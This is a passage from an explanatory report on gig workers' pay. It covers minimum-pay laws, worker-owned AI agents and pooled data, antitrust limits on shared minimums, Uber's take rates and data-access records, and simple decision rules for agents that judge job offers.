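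Platforms can also change whatever a law doesn't cover. In the week New York's minimum pay rate took effect, Uber Eats and DoorDash stopped showing customers the option to tip until after delivery. Average tips fell from $3.66 a delivery in November 2023 to $1.18 by January 2026, and DCWP puts couriers' total losses at $550 million. The city then required the apps to offer a tip before or during checkout. Average tips rose to $2.29, but the apps have at times set lower default tips in New York than elsewhere.

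Spain had similar trouble with employment status. After a 2021 law made delivery riders employees, Glovo, the largest company, kept hiring them as self-employed contractors, according to EUobserver. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* describes research that found one company had changed its operations to evade the law and had faced no penalties after a year. Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo. That suggests authorities can eventually enforce the law, but riders waited years for them to act.

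Platforms sometimes break even a clear rule. Peterson (2026) reports in *New York protects gig workers. California does not* that DoorDash agreed in September 2026 to pay $131.5 million to settle New York's claims that it had chronically underpaid couriers and paid them late. Peterson contrasts this with California, where platforms spent more than $200 million in 2020 to pass Proposition 22. The measure classified drivers as independent contractors and exempted the companies from the state's minimum wage laws, though it set a separate pay minimum for app-based work. Regulating platforms first may therefore mean waiting for a law that never passes, when drivers in California can already install a filter.

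These cases cast more doubt on whether regulation must come first than on whether it is needed. Seattle's minimum pay per delivery didn't raise couriers' monthly earnings, but no agent could have prevented the fall in tips or the extra competition either. New York's hourly minimum raised pay far more, and most of the harm to workers fell on those who lost access to the platforms.

### How regulation changes an agent's job

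Disclosure laws give agents better information. New York now requires delivery apps to show the routed distance of each trip in the offer and to send workers itemised pay statements every week. A filter can use the distance to calculate pay per mile before the courier accepts. Agents also make disclosure more useful, since a courier who has only seconds to answer an offer can't consult a written list of parameters.

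An agent could also help enforce pay floors. Under Seattle's original rates, a 20-minute, four-mile delivery must pay at least $11.76. If the platform paid $10.50, the agent could spot the missing $1.26 and save the record for a complaint. Few couriers would check every delivery by hand, and a platform has more reason to pay correctly if thousands of agents are checking.

Pay floors also reduce how much a worker can lose to a disloyal agent. Suppose a law guaranteed that every job the courier saw would net at least £15 an hour. The best job would still net £16, so a disloyal or careless agent could cost the courier no more than £1 an hour, compared with £3 when it picked the £13 job. A good agent would also be worth less, because the tired courier who would have accepted £11 would get at least £15 without help.

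That changes if the platform responds by limiting how many couriers can log on. An agent might then help its user most by booking a shift the moment one opens. The user would get a shift paying £15 an hour or more that would otherwise have gone to a courier without an agent.

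## The case for agents that workers own together

An agent that gets its user a shift another courier would have had does not help couriers as a group. It also has data on only one worker's offers, while the platform has records of everyone's. Some researchers and labour organisers therefore want workers to own agents jointly, pool the data the agents collect and decide together how to use it.

In the invented courier example, joint ownership would remove one cause of the £1 an hour lost to the agent's poor choice. Couriers could also recover some of the £2 lost to hidden facts by pooling their records of restaurant waits. By acting together, they might raise the pay for the best job above £20, which a loyal agent working for one courier can't do.

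### A network of workers' assistants

Li, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed such a network in *A Bottom-Up End-User Intelligent Assistant Approach to Empower Gig Workers*. Each worker would run an assistant on the same phone as the platform's app. The assistant would read every job offer from the screen and record its pay, distance and expected time, and whether the worker accepted it. Workers could also choose to share their location. The assistants would exchange these records in real time, and a predictive model would use them to estimate conditions across the whole market, including for workers outside the network.

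The assistant would then advise its user on whether to accept an offer, where to wait for the next one and which hours to work. It would consider more than pay. One driver told the researchers that she had caring duties and preferred to stay close to home. A simple filter would not account for this, but she could tell the assistant, which would explain its advice in terms of her duties and preference.

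Pooled records would also reveal differences in pay. The network could estimate what other drivers would have earned for the same job, or check whether one demographic group was earning less than another. A server could estimate what a customer paid by opening the customer version of the app, setting the same pick-up point and requesting a quote.

None of this requires the platform's cooperation, because the assistants use only what workers and customers can already see. Li and colleagues consider this essential, since platforms have a financial interest in refusing to help. But a platform can also act against the assistants. Uber has already accused GigU of reading drivers' screens to capture data in bulk, and it would have more grounds for complaint against a network that did the same and also requested fake quotes.

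The proposal was based on six interviews with drivers and two sessions with organisers in Chicago. These found some interest among workers but did not show whether the network would raise their pay. Li and colleagues had already built the screen reader, which works only on Android phones. *Crepe* (2024) presents a later version that researchers can set up without writing code, but its makers intend it only for research with participants' consent. Nobody appears to have built the full network.

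### What workers have built so far

Workers have mostly pooled records to find out how a platform pays them rather than to choose jobs. In 2020 the US delivery company Shipt was replacing its published pay formula, $5 plus 7.5% of the value of the customer's order, with an undisclosed one. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes a tool developed with worker organisers to measure the effect. Workers texted screenshots of their pay to a chatbot called the Shipt Calculator, and the researchers compared each payment with what the old formula would have given, such as $12.50 for a $100 order.

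The final dataset contained 5,271 orders from 140 workers. The new formula paid 8% more on average, but 41% of the workers earned less under it, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same workers tended to lose week after week. Any of them could have calculated their own loss, but they needed pooled records to see how pay had changed across the group. The share of workers who earned less may have been lower across Shipt as a whole, because organisers recruited the participants, and workers who suspected a pay cut had more reason to join.

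The Calculator worked better as a one-off audit than as an everyday tool. Almost half the workers sent all their screenshots on a single day. When Calacci and Pentland published their results, no worker group had adopted it without researchers' help, because running it and analysing the data required technical skills.

*FairFare* made collection easier by having drivers link their Uber accounts once, after which the tool downloaded their trips, including what each passenger had paid. A Colorado union recruited 45 drivers, and the average take rate on their 76,625 rides between 2017 and 2024 was 30%. Drivers who answered a survey had guessed 55%, but the rate on their own rides was 33%. Workers can therefore use pooled records to correct their own beliefs as well as platforms' claims.

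The union wanted the data for a campaign. In June 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring ride-hailing platforms to show drivers, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Organisers said FairFare had helped with the bill and that individual rides with take rates of 80% or more were especially useful. The researchers couldn't trace any of the law's wording to their data, and the abstract of *FairFare*'s 2026 journal version says only that it helped influence "state-level advocacy".

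*New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* (Schwarz, 2025) reports that FairFare had data on four million rides from more than 1,000 accounts by December 2025. FairFare may have closed since then. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, describes it as "put to rest" in an entry last updated in July 2026, but gives no reason. A related tool, *FareShare* (2025), helps unions estimate the wages drivers lose when platforms deactivate them.

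Driver's Seat Cooperative came closest to an agent that drivers owned. Its free app connected to drivers' accounts, logged their pay, time and miles, and showed which platform was paying best in their area. Users could join the cooperative, share its profits and serve on its board. In *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands*, Orchi reports that the app grew from 2,000 to more than 5,000 users between September 2021 and December 2022, and that drivers reported earning 13% more on average. Orchi worked for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the cooperative, and doesn't compare these earnings with those of drivers who didn't use the app.

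Driver's Seat appears to have wound down by early 2024. The Platform Co-op Directory, in an entry updated that March, describes the co-op's work mostly in the past tense and lists its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. The entry also lists only 10 members. If that figure is right, very few of the 5,000 users ever owned the app, unless the count was made after most members had left.

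GigSense uses a language model to help workers organise by identifying problems they share, such as late payment, and working out solutions. The paper *GigSense* (2024) reports a user study in which workers using the tool identified a broader range of problems and produced more feasible solutions. Orange, a French telecoms company that interviewed the tool's makers, reports that it needs further research, and there is no sign that workers use it widely.

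*Gig2Gether* (2025) presents another prototype for sharing data and observes that few such tools have become part of everyday gig work. Researchers have had more success with audits, such as *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a long-term study of Uber's pay. All these projects involved human workers, and none used a jointly owned AI agent to accept or decline jobs. The 13% figure from Driver's Seat is the closest thing to evidence that such an agent would raise earnings, and it is weak.

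### When many agents decline the same offer

Even if an agent raises its user's earnings, the same gain may not be available to everyone. Suppose ten couriers serve a town with 20 deliveries an hour, and each courier could make up to three. The customer pays £9 per delivery, with £5 going to the courier and £4 to the platform. If the couriers share the work evenly, each earns £10 an hour.

One courier's agent then starts declining anything below £6. The other nine couriers make all 20 deliveries and earn about £11.11 each, while the courier with the agent earns nothing. The platform loses nothing. It could still serve every customer if three couriers declined, because the other seven can make up to 21 deliveries. Some customers would go without only if a fourth courier also declined.

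If all ten decline, the platform loses £80 an hour until it responds.

| Platform's response | Couriers' hourly earnings | Platform's hourly share |
|---|---|---|
| Pays £6 out of its own share | £12 each | £60 |
| Pays £6 and charges customers £10, so orders fall to 18 | £10.80 each | £72 |
| Leaves customers waiting | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gives all the work to seven couriers who go back to £5 | £14.29 for seven, nothing for three | £80 |

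The couriers gain if the platform pays the extra £1, or if customers pay it and orders don't fall below 17 an hour. But the platform may prefer to wait, especially if it operates in hundreds of towns and the couriers have rent to pay. It could also recruit new couriers who have no agent.

The couriers would find it hard to stay united. If nine decline and one accepts, that courier can make three deliveries an hour at £5 each and earn £15, more than the £12 an hour they would all earn if the platform met their demand. Jointly owned agents could help by applying the same minimum for every member and showing members whether the others were keeping to it. Li and colleagues suggest using their network this way, with assistants recommending that workers decline every job of a certain kind as part of a labour protest. They also warn that customers whose jobs many workers dislike could wait longer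 or lose service.

Workers have already acted together without AI. Calacci and Pentland mention the "Blitz Up" campaign, in which the Seattle group Working Washington coordinated Postmates couriers to refuse jobs without a bonus. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, review research on drivers who log off together to trigger surge pricing, the higher fares that apply when drivers are scarce. One study they cite documented unusual driver shortages induced by dynamic pricing at 137 locations around the world.

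Wang and Fielbaum also simulated many AI agents in one market. They modelled Manhattan with 500 drivers and used language models as the drivers' agents. Each agent maximised its own driver's net income. The agents decided whether to accept the platform's paid offers to move to another area, rather than whether to accept trips. In some runs, only a share of the drivers had agents, and the rest followed the platform's instructions.

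The results depended on how the platform chose where to send drivers. When it sent them to areas where it had just lost passengers, the drivers with agents gained mostly by taking fares from the others. When it used a forecast of demand instead, those drivers served passengers who would otherwise have gone without a ride. So whether individual gains raise workers' combined earnings may depend as much on the platform's software as on the workers' agents. The simulated agents had no memory and worked separately, so the results don't show what jointly owned agents would achieve.

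Sharing information can also send too many workers to the same place. If every driver's agent learns that the airport is busy, all the drivers may go there and leave none in the city centre. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a related problem, outside any labour market, with groups of nine agents that all saw the same record. Groups using a model labelled Sol completed an average of six jobs out of eight. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also got a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine got the same number. The different numbers seem to have helped these agents make different choices, but they made no difference to another model, Haiku, which chose the same option every time.

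A cooperative's software would therefore have to divide drivers between places instead of giving them all the same advice. *Worse Together* (2026) supports central coordination more generally, since separate agents for separate users often did worse than a single coordinator across its four test environments. For drivers, however, a coordinator would have to decide which of them get to work at the airport.

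Pooling information could even lower freelancers' pay. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* notes that revealing more about bids on a platform intensifies price competition. If a freelancer's agent knew that the lowest rival bid was $400, it might bid $390, and the rival's agent might then bid $380. The freelancers could stop this by agreeing on a minimum bid, but that might be illegal.

### Antitrust limits on a shared minimum

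US antitrust law prohibits competitors from fixing prices and generally treats independent contractors as competing businesses. Employees can bargain over pay through a union because the law exempts them. Contractors have no such general exemption, which prevents most meaningful forms of union bargaining, according to *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (de Jong, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026). If the ten couriers were contractors in the US, their agreement to decline anything below a set price would probably be illegal.

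Setting the minimum through shared software might not avoid the antitrust problem. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department argued that landlords who supplied private data and used the recommendations were coordinating rents instead of competing. A regulator could make a similar argument against a cooperative that collected drivers' pay records and recommended the same minimum to all of them, even if the drivers never spoke to one another.

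A safer design would have the software report past average pay and let each driver choose a minimum. This would help drivers avoid bad offers but give up most of their power to make the platform pay more. In the ten-courier example, at least four couriers had to decline before the platform lost any business.

Some governments have created exceptions. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines say that EU competition law doesn't stop self-employed people who work alone through labour platforms from making collective agreements on their working conditions. Massachusetts voters approved a measure in 2024 that lets ride-hailing drivers unionise and bargain under state supervision, and California passed a similar law in 2025. State supervision matters because federal antitrust law generally tolerates limits on competition that a state authorises and actively oversees. But these exceptions are designed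 for negotiations with platforms, so they may not protect an app that declines low offers for thousands of drivers.

A union could use a shared agent to prepare for negotiations. In Denmark, the cleaning platform Hilfr and the union 3F reached an agreement in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The paper also describes Spain's 2021 law on delivery riders, which entitles employees' representatives to information about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions. A union could give that information to its members' agents. But the paper finds that union responses to AI still cover only a minority of workers.

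### Privacy in pooled records

Pooled records would reveal the lowest pay members would accept, so a cooperative would have to keep those records from platforms. FairFare stored drivers' names separately from their trips and let drivers delete their data, but its makers acknowledged that a platform might get a court order to identify participating drivers. FairFare also relied on the company Argyle to retrieve the records, so drivers had to trust Argyle too.

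Individual consent doesn't fully protect workers, because data about one person often reveals something about others, as Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* If 80 of a town's 100 couriers share their records, anyone with access to the pool can guess fairly well what the other 20 would accept. Nicole and colleagues therefore favour collective decisions about how to use data. A cooperative could let its members vote on whether to sell their records, but the 20 couriers outside it would have no say.

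Many workers may not want to share information. De Jong and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that gig workers hesitate to reveal their earnings because they don't want to help competitors and fear retaliation from platforms. A courier who has found a quiet restaurant with generous tips, for example, has little reason to tell other couriers.

### Paying for a cooperative agent

A cooperative has no outside owner to satisfy, but it still needs money. Driver's Seat relied partly on grants and impact investors. It also sold aggregate data and insights to city governments, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). The sales kept the app free for drivers, but the cooperative then earned money from someone other than the people it advised. City planners aren't trying to lower drivers' pay, so the conflict was milder than if the customer had been a platform.

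Subscriptions would avoid that conflict. If all 5,000 users of Driver's Seat had paid GigU's price of $6.95 a month, the cooperative would have received about $417,000 a year. That might pay for a few engineers, but they would have to keep the app working whenever a platform changed its own.

Cooperatives that run entire platforms have faced similar difficulties. Tortorici (2026) surveyed platform cooperatives around the world, received 86 replies from 245 organisations and recorded 60 failures. New York's Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing platform, had raised only about $300,000 by June 2021, mostly as debt, while its rivals had been raising venture capital for years. It attracted drivers by promising $30 an hour. In Documented's *The Rise and Fall of NYC’s Driver-Owned Ride-Share*, a former data engineer said the guarantee required software the cooperative hadn't yet developed.

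The Drivers Cooperative is still operating, but *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* finds that the cooperative's efforts to grow separated the platform from the members who were supposed to control it. The same could happen to a cooperative that builds work agents if its engineers and funders make the important decisions.

### Conflicts among members

Members who control their agent may still want different things from it. Suppose a cooperative has 30 full-time couriers who work 40 hours a week and 70 occasional ones who work five. The occasional couriers have 70% of the votes but do less than a quarter of the work. They might vote for an agent that shares out the busy Friday evening shifts equally, while the full-time couriers, who depend on those shifts, would want priority. If votes were weighted by hours worked, the full-time couriers could outvote the occasional ones instead.

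Members could also cheat. A driver might keep others away from the airport by falsely reporting that it was quiet. *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (2024) leaves governance, ownership and the integrity of shared data as open questions. Reading offers directly from members' screens would make false reports harder, though it would expose more of each member's work to the cooperative.

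The hardest conflict is between the group and a single member. Suppose the cooperative has legally set a £6 minimum, and one courier needs £5 tonight for electricity. An agent that declines the £5 job may be helping couriers as a group, but it isn't acting in that courier's interests. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, following the cooperative's minimum would count as less faithful delegation, just as following a platform's preference would. The cooperative could let members override the minimum whenever they wanted, but if enough did so, the platform would have no reason to pay £6.

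## How much an agent can learn about pay

To set a sensible minimum, whether for one courier or a cooperative, an agent needs to know what jobs usually pay and how long they take. It can read some of this from each offer but has to estimate the rest from past jobs. The most detailed evidence on how well such estimates work comes from Uber drivers in Britain who obtained their own records.

### What workers see, and when

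Uber doesn't show drivers how it calculates the pay in an offer, but in 2022 it told The Markup that the factors included the trip's estimated length and duration, surge pricing and demand at the destination. An agent can read or estimate the length and duration, but it can't see demand at the destination, which also affects how long the driver will wait for the next passenger.

Uber's British drivers used to see what each passenger had paid in their weekly earnings report. Uber removed those fares when it introduced dynamic pricing, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. One driver who had asked told Binns and colleagues that a passenger had paid £64 and Uber had kept half. Since the winter of 2024–25, Uber has shown drivers its average take rate for the week, but not for each trip.

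Couriers know less than freelancers about their pay when they accept a job, because customers may tip later and a slow restaurant can halve the hourly rate. Freelancers name their own price, so they know what a fixed-price job will pay, but not how many hours it will take or, usually, what their rivals have bid.

| Worker | Before accepting or bidding | Afterwards | Normally never |
|---|---|---|---|
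| Uber driver in Britain | Expected earnings, and usually the destination | Weekly earnings and Uber's average take rate | Each passenger's fare and the pay formula |
| Restaurant courier in New York | Offered pay and routed distance | Later tips and an itemised weekly statement | The pay formula and the restaurant's usual delay |
| Freelancer | The client's description and budget | Whether the bid won, and the hours the job took | Each rival's bid and how the platform ranked them |

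### What 258 drivers' records showed

The British records came from data access requests. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, had drivers sign affidavits allowing it to request their data from Uber. Binns and colleagues analysed the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They held a session with 15 drivers to help decide what to measure, then compared the year before Uber introduced dynamic pricing with the year after. Dynamic pricing began in London in February 2023 and reached the rest of the UK by that summer.

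Drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 an hour after adjusting for inflation, a drop of 14%. Those figures count all the time drivers were logged on and available. Pay per hour spent driving to passengers or carrying them fell from £37.01 to £35.91, or 3%. Neither measure deducts fuel, insurance or maintenance.

Most of the drop therefore came from more time spent waiting. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second suggests that drivers had a passenger to collect or carry for about 60% of their time before the change and 53% after it. If they had stayed busy 60% of the time, their hourly pay would have fallen only to about £21.50. An agent that compared new offers with last year's would have noticed slightly lower pay per trip and missed about four-fifths of the loss.

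The average also hides differences between drivers. Of the 114 drivers for whom Binns and colleagues had monthly records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The audit describes this as a larger drop than the one across all drivers, which makes sense only if these two figures are not adjusted for inflation. Newcomers earned more than established drivers, which raised the overall average for the second year.

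The drivers who did better hadn't worked noticeably different hours or driven for longer. They accepted a slightly higher proportion of offers, but that doesn't mean accepting more would have helped the others, because drivers who receive better offers have more reason to accept them.

Before dynamic pricing, Uber took a fixed 25% of each fare. Afterwards its median cut rose to 29%, while the mean stayed at 25%. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger paid. Those loss-making trips pulled the mean down, so Uber could accurately say its average cut was stable even though it was taking more than 25% of a typical fare.

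Uber's mean take rate can also stay stable while its income rises, because Uber took a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average of the two rates is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept per hour of a driver's trip time, before its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. They don't mention adjusting these figures for inflation, so rising prices may account for part of the increase.

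The 258 drivers were volunteers from a UK workforce of about 100,000, and people who already had problems with Uber may have been more likely to sign up, though the volunteers were broadly similar to other drivers in age and sex. A bigger problem is that the audit can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes at the time. Drivers complained of a recruitment drive that had brought in thousands of newcomers, which would have lengthened waits under the old pricing too. Since waiting explains most of the fall in pay, dynamic pricing may have caused much less of it than the before-and-after comparison suggests. The evidence on take rates is firmer, because a fixed commission could not have varied from trip to trip.

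### Predicting pay from past trips

Binns and colleagues also tested whether past trips could predict pay. They trained linear regressions, a simple kind of statistical model, on more than 60 variables, including a trip's distance, duration and time of day. They then measured how well each model predicted pay in other years.

Their measure, R², is 1 minus the model's total squared error divided by the total squared error from guessing the average every time. A perfect model scores 1, one that only matches guessing the average scores 0, and worse models score below 0, with no lower limit.

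| Trips used for training | Trips predicted | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.837 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.023 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.886 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.787 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.833 |

When predicting 2023 pay, the model trained on 2022 trips had squared errors 55 times as large as those from guessing the 2023 average for every trip. An agent that relied on it would have given very bad advice just as Uber changed its pricing. But the model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. A provider that pooled recent records from many drivers could therefore work out much of an undisclosed pay rule, at least until the platform changed it again.

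In the last two rows, however, models trained on trips from 2017 and 2019, long before dynamic pricing, still predicted pay in 2023 and 2024 fairly well. They would probably have failed if the new system had completely changed how pay depended on time and distance. The score of −54 may partly reflect a fragile model that relied on a variable whose values changed, and a simpler model might have scored higher.

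An agent could protect its user by comparing, every day, its predictions with actual pay. If the errors suddenly grew, it could stop using the model and rely on the pay and time shown in each offer until it had enough new records.

Even a model that scores 0.886 can make costly mistakes. If pay for individual trips typically varied by £8 around the average, its predictions would typically be wrong by about £2.70. Some of its accuracy may also come simply from longer trips paying more.

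The offer already states what the trip pays, so the driver mainly needs to know whether a better offer is likely to come soon. The models were designed to predict the pay for a given trip, not which trip Uber would offer next.

### Whether the agent counts waiting time

An agent that knew every trip's pay could still make its user poorer by maximising hourly pay without counting waiting time. From 2020 to 2024, the drivers in the audit averaged £29.46 an hour without waiting time and £15.98 with it. These averages include the pandemic, when demand was low, and appear not to be adjusted for inflation.

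The difference matters legally in Britain. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court agreed with an employment tribunal that Uber drivers' working time included time logged on and available for trips. Binns and colleagues say Uber still pays only for driving to passengers and carrying them. Extra drivers waiting nearby cost Uber very little and help passengers get a car quickly.

Suppose a driver logs on for eight hours. A filter that accepts only trips paying at least £40 an hour gets the driver one hour of work, while a filter that accepts trips at £24 an hour gets the driver six. The first filter looks better if waiting time is excluded, at £40 an hour against £24. But the driver earns £40 for the day with the first filter and £144 with the second.

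Leaving out waiting time can also make an agent too willing to accept trips. A half-hour trip that pays £12 looks better than one that pays £10. But if the driver then waits 30 minutes for the next passenger after the first trip and only five after the second, the driver earns £12 an hour from the first and about £17 an hour from the second.

Platforms have a reason to prefer the measure that excludes waiting, because it gives a higher hourly figure. According to Sellers in *Uber's insurance story has a $5.8 billion problem*, Uber defended its US pay in 2026 by saying that median earnings were more than $30 per "utilized hour", including tips. That may be accurate, but drivers' earnings also have to cover the hours they spend waiting for passengers. Nothing published shows which measure Uber Assistant uses. If it used the one in Uber's statement, it could recommend that a driver wait in a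 quiet area without counting the unpaid time.

### Uber's share of US fares

Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, has published several studies of Uber's take rate in the United States. An earlier study, using figures from Gridwise, YipitData and other sources, estimated that the rate had reached 40% by the third quarter of 2023. An Uber spokesperson called Sherman's take-rate findings "wildly and historically misleading", according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*.

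In June 2026 Sherman published a study of three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa who had completed about 50,000 trips over nine years. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reports that Uber's share of fares rose from 15–20% about a decade ago to more than half on some rides. The gap between fares and drivers' pay began to widen in 2019, when Uber cut drivers' pay, and grew sharply after Uber introduced upfront pricing in 2022. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) adds that drivers' pay stagnated after the 2022 change while fares kept rising.

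All three drivers had worked in the same city for at least five years and mainly drove for UberX and mid-tier services, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*. That makes it easier to compare years, but three long-serving drivers can't represent a national workforce. Uber made the same objection, saying the study drew sweeping conclusions from "a few individual stories". It put its take rate at about 21% in the third quarter of 2025, after insurance and third-party costs.

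Much of the disagreement concerns insurance, which Sherman counts as part of Uber's share and Uber does not. Uber says in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that insurance made up 31% of the average fare in California in December 2025, but only 17% in Florida and 15% in Texas. Sellers reports that Uber's take rate on the Texas driver's trips had passed 50%. On a $40 fare, that driver would get less than $20. Insurance at the Texas average would cost $6, leaving Uber with more than $14, or over 35%. Insurance therefore explains only about half of the gap between this driver's figure and Uber's average. Other costs may explain some of the rest, or the driver may be unusual.

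Other estimates mostly fall between Uber's figure and Sherman's. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Drivers Union, used drivers' tax data on more than 1.4 million trips and found that Uber's average cut rose from $4.69 a trip in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024.

| Evidence | Whose trips | Uber's share of the fare |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | US average | About 20%, after insurance |
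| Binns and colleagues | 258 UK drivers, after dynamic pricing | Mean 25%, median 29% |
| FairFare | 45 Colorado drivers, 2017–2024 | 30% |
| *Taking Seattle for a Ride* | Seattle drivers | 35% |
| Consumer Reports | Test rides on Uber and Lyft | 43% to 49.5% |
| Sherman's June 2026 study | Three drivers in Texas and Florida | Over 50% on some rides |

Uber has a reasonable objection to the test rides. It pays drivers partly for the distance they travel to collect a passenger, but the volunteer drivers and passengers sat in the same room. Because the drivers had almost no distance to cover, they earned less than usual and Uber kept more. An agent that compares drivers' pay for the same trip would also need to allow for pickup distance, since one driver may earn £3 more for coming from farther away.

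The take rate is also a poor guide to drivers' total earnings. *Unpacking Uber and Lyft's Take Rates* (2025), by NELP, which campaigns for workers' rights, reports that average weekly earnings fell between 2023 and 2024, from $531 to $513 for Uber drivers and from $370 to $318 for Lyft drivers. Drivers may have earned less per hour or worked fewer hours.

### Different insurance charges for the same route

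Sherman also tested whether the insurance charges on Uber's trip receipts made sense. One driver had repeatedly driven the same Tesla Model Y about 60 miles between Ithaca, New York, and Syracuse airport. Sherman examined 100 of these trips, according to Sellers, or 120, according to Benzinga's *Uber's Insurance Charges Varied by Ride Despite the Same Route and Driver*. Uber's estimate of "commercial auto insurance and operational expenses" for these trips ranged from $13.75 to $50.

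The day, time and type of service didn't explain the variation, but the charge rose with the passenger's fare and fell as the driver's pay rose. Sellers reports that the charge was $3.00 higher when the fare was $10 above average, and $4.30 higher when the driver's pay was $10 below average.

This is strong evidence that the charge doesn't measure the risk of the particular trip, though it covers only one driver on one route. It doesn't prove that Uber invented the cost, because the company might divide its total insurance and operating expenses among trips in proportion to what it keeps from each fare, which would produce much the same pattern. According to Sellers, Uber has not explained how it calculates the charge for individual trips. Its published reply about "individual stories" doesn't address the question.

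An agent couldn't use such a charge to work out what Uber really earned. Suppose a passenger pays $120 and the driver receives $60, whatever the size of the charge. If the charge is $13.75, Uber appears to keep $46.25, or 39% of the fare. If the charge is $50, Uber appears to keep $10, or 8%.

The agent doesn't need the take rate to choose between offers. Suppose one trip pays the driver £20 for half an hour from a £40 fare, and another pays £16 for the same time from a £20 fare. Uber keeps half of the first fare and a fifth of the second, but the driver should still take the first. The take rate matters more to a union or a lawmaker, because it helps show whether the platform could afford to pay more.

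### What a data access request delivers

Data access requests can supply the past records an agent needs, but not quickly. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond and lets it take two more for complex requests. Binns and colleagues found that getting answers from platforms often required complaints to regulators and legal representation. An agent whose provider requested records in January 2023 might not have received them until after Uber changed its pricing in London.

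The records are also hard to piece together. A response from Uber typically contained 40 to 45 files, most of them tables from different parts of its systems. The files had no ID linking a payment to its trip, so the researchers had to match the two by time. They couldn't do this for reimbursements, such as those for London's congestion charge.

Some fields changed without warning. Until February 2022, the "original fare" field showed what the passenger had paid. It then stopped matching the passenger's fare, and Uber's commission disappeared from the payment records. The field matched again a year later, after dynamic pricing began. The researchers noticed by checking with drivers and passengers, and they excluded that year from their analysis of Uber's take rate. An agent that read the files automatically could have reported a change in the take rate when only the field's meaning had changed.

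Even so, the records show when a driver was waiting, heading to a passenger or carrying one, which offers don't. From a year of this data, an agent could estimate how long its user usually waits after dropping someone off in each part of the city at different times of day. Pooling records from many drivers would give better estimates for places the user rarely visits. The researchers didn't test such an agent, though the affidavits suggest that a provider could request the data on its users' behalf.

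### Judging an offer in seconds

Disclosure helps an agent most when the information arrives with the offer. According to Binns and colleagues, Colorado's 2024 law requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it, so an agent can use those facts to assess the offer. The law also requires disclosures after the trip, which can help the agent check past pay but come too late to affect the decision to accept.

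The weekly average share that Uber shows British drivers helps with neither task. An average near 25% could reassure a driver even if Uber took half of the most expensive fares. Uber also subtracts passengers' discounts when it calculates its share. If a passenger has a £4 discount on a £20 trip and the driver gets £14, Uber's share is £6 by the researchers' method and £2 by Uber's.

A driver's agent could make a good decision with a fairly simple rule. It should accept a trip if

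P − C ≥ R × (T + W₁ − W₀)

Here P is the pay offered and C is the driver's costs. R is what the driver usually earns per hour of driving and waiting, after costs. T is the time needed to reach the passenger and complete the trip, W₁ is the expected wait at the destination, and W₀ is the expected wait for another offer if the driver declines. The right-hand side is what the driver's time would normally be worth.

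Suppose a driver usually earns £16 an hour and is offered £17 for a trip with £3 in costs. The trip will take 33 minutes, including the pick-up. The driver would expect to wait 25 minutes for the next job at the destination, compared with 10 minutes at the current location. Accepting therefore uses 48 minutes, including the 15 minutes of extra waiting. That time would normally be worth £12.80, so the £14 left after costs is a good deal. If the expected wait at the destination were 40 minutes, the offer would look the same on the screen, but accepting would use 63 minutes, worth £16.80, and the agent should decline.

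The agent can do the calculation in a fraction of a second, using the pay from the screen, the costs from the driver and the usual hourly earnings from past records. Waiting times are harder to estimate, because last month's average may be wrong on a night when a concert has just finished. Uber can forecast them better, and says it already considers demand at the destination when setting pay. A law could require Uber to include the expected wait with each offer. For couriers, the equivalent would be the expected delay at the restaurant.

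A freelancer's agent has to weigh the larger gain from a higher bid against the lower chance of winning. Suppose a job would take ten hours that the freelancer values at $20 each. A $500 bid would bring a gain of $300 with a 20% chance of winning, which is worth $60 on average. A $400 bid would bring a gain of only $200, but with a 35% chance of winning it is worth $70, so it is the better bid. To estimate those chances, the agent needs the results of many similar bids, which the platform has and an outside agent usually doesn't.

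Platforms could help agents by announcing when their pay formulas change, without revealing the formulas. An agent in early 2023 could then have stopped relying on a model trained on 2022 trips. The EU's Platform Work Directive already requires notice of some such changes. A machine-readable notice giving the date of the change and the names of any data fields whose meaning has changed would let an agent discard its old estimates before they cost the driver money.

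## How rankings shape what an agent finds and chooses

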